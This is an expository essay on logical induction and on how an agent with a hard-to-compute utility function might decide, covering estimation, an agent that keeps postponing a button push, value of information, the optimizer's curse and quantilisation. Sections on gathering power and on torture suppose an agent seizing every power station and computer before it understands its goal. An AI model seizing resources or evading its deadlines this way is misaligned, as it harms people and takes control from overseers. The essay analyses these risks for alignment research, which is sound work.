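Suppose a share pays $1 if the nth digit of π is a 7, and the agent always prices it at 20 cents. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader that sells these shares earns 10 cents on each, on average. The trader can limit its losses by starting with tiny bets and increasing them as its winnings grow. Its profits would have no limit, so a logical inductor can't keep the price at 20 cents. At 10 cents, the trader earns nothing on average unless it has a fast way to predict the digits.

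The logical induction criterion weakens an older test of rationality, which says that nobody should be able to construct a "Dutch book", a set of bets on which the agent is certain to lose money. Anyone who knows one logical fact that the agent doesn't can construct such a set, so only an agent that knows all of mathematics passes the older test. Logical induction protects the agent only against traders whose strategies an efficient program can generate.

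Garrabrant and his co-authors also describe a program that meets the criterion. For any one trader, the program can find prices at which that trader has nothing to gain by trading. It combines the traders into a single "supertrader", adds more of them each day, and sets prices that leave the supertrader nothing to gain. A shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), emphasises how much follows from this one criterion. If a pattern in mathematics can be described efficiently, the agent learns it faster than the deductive process can prove the individual cases. When a program only ever prints numbers in a certain range, the agent comes to expect this before it can run the program. It also learns that "the program prints 0" and "the program prints 1" exclude each other, so its credences in the two add up to no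 more than about 1.

A logical inductor is computable, yet given enough time it also predicts sequences at least as well as the uncomputable universal prior, up to a constant factor.

### Estimating a number from its definition

Because the market prices sentences and a utility is a number, Garrabrant and colleagues let a formula stand for the number that satisfies it. For example, "x² = 9 and x > 0" stands for 3. The axioms must prove that exactly one number satisfies the formula. A definition that leaves U without a value when Ada's deliberation never ends would fail this condition, but one that sets U to 0 in that case can meet it.

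If a number X lies between 0 and 1, the agent can estimate it from its credences that X exceeds various thresholds:

E(X) = (1/k) × Σ P("X > i/k"), summed over i = 0, 1, …, k − 1.

Suppose X is the score that Ada would give to heating the henhouse. With k = 5, the agent needs five credences.

| Sentence | Credence |
|---|---|
| X > 0 | 0.95 |
| X > 0.2 | 0.90 |
| X > 0.4 | 0.70 |
| X > 0.6 | 0.40 |
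| X > 0.8 | 0.10 |

They add up to 3.05, so the estimate is 0.61. A larger k gives a finer estimate, and a logical inductor uses more thresholds as the days pass.

To choose, the agent needs a utility estimate for each action it could take. The essay on indirect decision theory on Arbital writes this as the expected utility given do(a), but acknowledges that it doesn't explain what do(a) means. The difficulty is worst for an agent that runs a fixed program and has a goal like Christiano's 2012 one, where U is a single number with no input. If the program in fact outputs A, the sentence "my program outputs B" contradicts the program's own code. Anything follows from a contradiction, so an agent that reasoned carefully about B might conclude that B leads to paradise, or to disaster.

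Mathematicians can answer some questions of this kind. For example, they can say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be non-modular elliptic curves (a kind of curve that the theorem's proof rules out). Garrabrant and his co-authors would like an agent to reason similarly. They describe logical induction's performance on such questions as interesting but unclear. The rest of this section assumes that the agent has usable estimates for every action.

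### Guarantees for the long run only

The theorems about logical inductors describe what happens eventually or in the limit, and the known bounds on how long this takes are poor. A logical inductor would still meet the logical induction criterion if its prices for the first trillion days were replaced with nonsense, because no trader can make unlimited profits in a finite number of days. So we can't infer from the criterion how good the agent's estimates are on the day it has to decide about the henhouse.

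The program that Garrabrant and his co-authors describe is also far too slow to use, and they call the result "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account". It supports the idea that an agent can reason sensibly about a goal it can't compute, but engineers would need a method fast enough to use, and the theorems wouldn't automatically apply to it.

More time doesn't help with every sentence. With any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted, so the market never settles the bets on them. The agent's credence in such a sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, which need not be high even if the sentence is true.

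An agent may check that "no push on day n" holds for more and more days without becoming certain that nobody ever pushes the button. Garrabrant and colleagues report that no computable method can become certain of every true general claim in arithmetic by checking cases if its beliefs also become logically consistent in the limit. If a goal depends on such claims, as goals about the button or about humanity never dying out may, the agent can therefore remain unsure however long it thinks.

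### Always expecting to press the button later

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* concedes that an agent using logical induction might put off pushing the button forever. This applies only when delay has some real benefit. Otherwise, if the agent has any doubt about whether it will push the button later, it has a reason to push it now.

Even a real benefit from waiting may not be enough to make the agent wait forever. In the earlier version, pushing on day t is worth 1 − 1/t and never pushing is worth 0. If the agent never pushed, its credence in "I never push" would settle above 0, because a logical inductor rules a sentence out completely only if the axioms refute it, and true axioms don't refute a true sentence. If the credence settled at 0.05, waiting would be worth at most 0.95. On a late enough day pushing would be worth more than that, so the agent would push after all.

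An agent can keep waiting if the expected benefit of waiting doesn't shrink. Suppose pushing the button is worth 5 until a particular program halts and 10 afterwards, while never pushing it is worth −10. If the agent has a credence of 0.9 that the program will halt, waiting for it to halt is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so the agent waits. If the program never halts but the axioms don't prove this, the credence could stay at 0.9. The agent would then pass up a guaranteed 5 every day and end up with −10.

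In Demski's case, the agent is unsure about its own future choices instead of someone else's program. After examining its own decision-making as well as it can, it has concluded that it will probably push at some point. It can't keep expecting to push by a date it can name, such as the day whose number is double today's, because those predictions keep failing and a trader could profit by betting against them. But a prediction that it will push some day has no deadline, so no trader can profit by betting against it. The agent's belief is false but coherent, and Demski compares it to a belief in nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary whole number and which the axioms of arithmetic can't exclude.

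He regards this as a possible alignment problem, and it isn't clear what feedback would correct it. A fixed deadline would work for the button. A deadline is riskier for an agent that keeps postponing a decision about hens because it expects to understand Ada's views better soon, since the agent may still be wrong about her when the deadline arrives.

### Paying for a better estimate

The agent choosing between A and B could first try to determine whether the sentence is true. It would then take A and get 10 if the sentence is true, or take B and get 6 if it is false. The expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, minus any utility lost by doing the computation. Acting immediately has an expected utility of 7, so computing first is better if it loses less than 1.8.

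| Credence in the sentence | Acting now | Settling first, before costs | Most worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.60 | 6 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 9.96 | 0.06 |

The computation is worth most at a credence of 0.6, where A and B are tied, and almost nothing when the agent is nearly sure.

Partial evidence can be valuable too. Suppose a quick check gives a positive result 90% of the time if the sentence is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The agent expects a positive result with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. After a positive result, its credence rises to about 0.91 and it takes A. After a negative result, its credence falls to about 0.23 and it takes B. This plan has expected utility 6.3 + 1.86 = 8.16, so the check is worth up to 1.16. A weaker check, with a positive result 60% of the time if the sentence is true and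 50% if it is false, is worth nothing because the agent's credence is about 0.65 even after a negative result, so it takes A either way.

This reasoning makes sense only if the agent expects its later credences to be better than its present ones. Logical inductors do learn to trust their future beliefs, but logical induction doesn't tell the agent which sentences to work on. Garrabrant and his co-authors say that a good method should concentrate on the sentences that matter to a decision and refine its credences in them only until the right choice becomes clear, and that theirs doesn't. An agent using it could work on irrelevant sentences, such as those about the digits of π, until it was too late to keep the hens from freezing.

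An agent also has to spend computation on deciding how long to think. If it calculated the exact value of every possible computation before starting any, it would never start one, so in practice it needs rough rules for when to stop.

### Gathering power before understanding the goal

The value of settling the sentence grows with the stakes. If A yields 10 billion and B yields 6 billion, settling it is worth up to 1.8 billion. An agent whose utility function covers the entire future of the universe could therefore have reason to devote enormous resources to working out the function's values. More computing power helps with that whatever the answer is, so the agent can have good reason to acquire it before it has any idea what it values.

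Estimating the utility creates a danger even if the definition is exactly right. Suppose an agent with utilities between 0 and 1 must choose between two plans for the future. One is worth 1 and the other 0, but the agent can't tell which is which, so picking one at random has an expected utility of 0.5. It could find out by taking over every power station and computer on Earth. If it estimates the harm from doing this at 0.01, it calculates that taking over is worth 0.99. If the definition actually puts the harm at 0.9, taking over is worth 0.1, and picking at random would have been better.

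The agent's estimate of the harm from taking the power stations depends on the same definition that it is trying to work out. By the time it finishes the calculation and learns that it shouldn't have taken them, it has already done so.

Readers discussed this problem when Christiano published his construction in 2012. One suggested the term "eventually-Friendly AI" for a system whose goal is correct but very hard to work out. Until it works out the goal, the system pursues whatever is generally useful, at the expense of things it will later realise it values. If the goal's definition were too complicated, this harmful phase might never end, and the system could use up the universe without producing anything of value.

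Another reader was less worried, because an agent clever enough to see that taking over our world would serve its goal could probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything. He thought it more likely that the agent would achieve nothing with a realistic amount of computing power.

An agent that is still learning, though, is likely to see that computers are useful much sooner than it sees that it shouldn't cut off a hospital's electricity. Almost any goal gives it a reason to want computers, so it can reach the first conclusion without understanding Ada. To reach the second, it has to know something about what she cares about.

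Uncertainty can also make the agent more careful, because it has a reason to keep anything it can't rebuild until it knows whether that thing matters. Suppose it could do the same calculation on spare machines without harming anyone, and the delay lowered utility by only 0.001. This option would have a utility of 0.999, so even an agent that badly underestimates the harm would choose it over taking the power stations. That may no longer hold if the harmless option is much slower or if a rival agent might act first. If the delay lowered utility by 0.05, the same agent would take the power stations.

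One reader noted that a goal defined by coherent extrapolated volition could have the same problem. Another replied that designers who had worked out some of the theory of human values beforehand might give the agent enough guidance to avoid doing harm at the start. Participants also suggested using confinement to limit what the agent can do until it understands its goal. QACI's designers later made confinement a requirement for their first AI.

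### Whether the agent would know that torture is bad

Christiano answered such worries with his torture example. An agent that can follow any reasoning people can knows that Ada would give torture a low score. His answer also assumes that the deliberation works, and that it works for the reasons people think it does.

One reader objected with a variation on the definition in which the designers replace the recordings of Ada's brain with a cryptographic hash of them, which is practically impossible to turn back into the recordings. The designers also add an instruction to recover the recordings by trying every possible file until one matches the hash.

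The new definition has the same value as the old one if only one file matches the hash. For that, the hash must be about as long as the compressed recordings, because many files would share a much shorter hash. People who know where the hash came from can still say that torture probably gets a low score, but an agent that can't break the hash can't learn this from the formula. It therefore isn't safe to assume that the agent can do all the reasoning we can.

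Under logical induction, an agent learns patterns that an efficient program can detect, but a good hash hides such patterns. An agent with only the formula might therefore treat the bits of the missing file like coin flips. It would then have no reason to expect a lower score for torturing people than for feeding them, though it would still have a reason to want a faster computer.

Christiano replied that the agent could still copy people's ways of reasoning about one another, or simply ask them.

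The reader doubted that either copying human reasoning or asking would work. To copy human reasoning, the agent would first need a usable model of a human, which it might not be able to form with its initial computing power, even from the unscrambled brain recordings. It also wasn't clear what question the agent would ask, or how anyone could answer it without a formal definition of torture.

The reply about asking seems too pessimistic. An agent that has learned a human language can understand the word "torture" without a formal definition, and someone could tell it "this string is a hash of recordings of Ada's brain, and Ada hates torture". Systems that learn from large amounts of human writing also start out knowing a good deal about people, so the agent wouldn't have to build its model of humans from the recordings. But it would still have to treat what people tell it as evidence about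 a mathematical object. We treat a calculator's answers as evidence in this way, and we believe them because calculators have been right about sums we could check. The agent can't check claims about the hash in the same way, so how much it believes them depends on how its designers set up its reasoning.

The hash objection therefore shows that the formula alone can't guarantee that a capable agent won't torture people, and that the agent needs evidence connecting the formula with the world. It doesn't show that such an agent would torture people. The original definition has the same limitation to a lesser extent, because brain recordings are also hard to interpret for anything that doesn't already know what a brain is.

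The later definition in *Eliciting latent knowledge* was partly a response to this difficulty, since it relies on predictions about real people over the next day. A reader asked whether the agent could still make these predictions if a long chain of delegates led to a person in a very improbable and unfamiliar future. Christiano answered that he wanted the chain to stay with people very similar to those who would actually exist, partly because strange ones are hard to reason about. Even then, the agent would reason about later delegates only abstractly and couldn't predict any particular thing they would say. So it might be confident that they would condemn torture but have no idea what they would conclude about hens.

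### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Errors in the agent's estimates also do more damage when it has more options to choose from. Suppose two actions are both worth 6, and the agent's estimate of each is independently and equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. Each estimate is right on average, but the agent picks the action with the higher estimate. The higher estimate is 4 a quarter of the time, when both are too low, and 8 otherwise, so it averages 7 even though the action is worth 6. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*.

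The option with the highest estimated utility tends to be overestimated by more as the number of options grows. If all the options have the same true utility and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the overestimate is about 1.5 for 10 options, 3.2 for 1,000, and 4.9 for a million.

The problem gets worse when some options are harder to judge than others. Suppose the agent can either heat the henhouse, which it knows has a value of about 10, or choose one of 1,000 strange plans. The true values of the strange plans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, but the agent's errors in estimating them have a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate among the strange plans is about 33, so the agent chooses that plan over heating the henhouse. When a goal covers whole world histories, the strange plans are the ones least like anything people have thought about, and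 a powerful agent can consider very many of them.

An agent that knows how unreliable its estimates are can correct for this. In the example, only 1/101 of the variation in the estimates comes from real differences between the strange plans. The agent should therefore multiply an estimate of 33 by 1/101, which gives about 0.33, and heat the henhouse. In general, if an agent's credences account for the size of its errors, picking the highest expected utility doesn't lead to disappointment on average. The curse affects agents that treat a raw estimate as an expected utility.

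To make the correction, the agent has to know how large its errors are. In a logical induction market, it could learn this from a trader who always bets against the option the agent ranks highest. If proofs later revealed the true values, the trader would make money and the estimates for top-ranked options would fall. For a moral utility function that nobody can compute, the proofs may never come, in which case the trader would not profit and the estimates would not fall. The agent could test itself on simple cases where it can compute the utility, but its errors there might be much smaller than its errors about strange plans.

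### What caution costs

A designer could make the agent more cautious than expected utility requires. One simple rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. In the first example, A might yield 0 and B always yields 6, so the agent chooses B and gives up an expected gain of 1.

The rule also discourages learning. Suppose settling the sentence reduces utility by 1. The agent would then get 8.8 − 1 = 7.8 on average, but only 6 − 1 = 5 if the sentence is false. This is worse than taking B immediately, so the agent leaves the sentence unsettled. An agent following this rule would never give up utility to learn whether hens matter if it could get a tolerable result without knowing.

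For large moral questions, every option may be terrible on some view that the agent can't rule out. A worst-case rule's choice then depends entirely on which views the agent takes seriously enough to include. Worst-case reasoning can also favour the riskier policy, as it did in Wyeth and Hutter's example of histories that break off.

Another approach is to limit how hard the agent searches. In *quantilisation*, a rule Jessica Taylor proposed, the agent starts from a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those a sensible person might make. It ranks them by estimated utility and picks one at random from, say, the top 1%. No plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the original distribution. If one ordinary plan in a million is catastrophic, the agent's chance of picking a catastrophic one is at most 1 in 10,000, however wrong its estimates are.

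This protection is useful because it doesn't depend on understanding the utility function. But it requires a safe distribution to start from, and the risk accumulates over repeated choices. Over 10,000 independent choices at the maximum risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%, compared with 1% for someone who picks ordinary plans. The agent also gives up most of what a powerful search could find. If only one ordinary plan in a billion would solve a problem that people can't solve, the agent has at most a one in ten million chance of picking it on each try.
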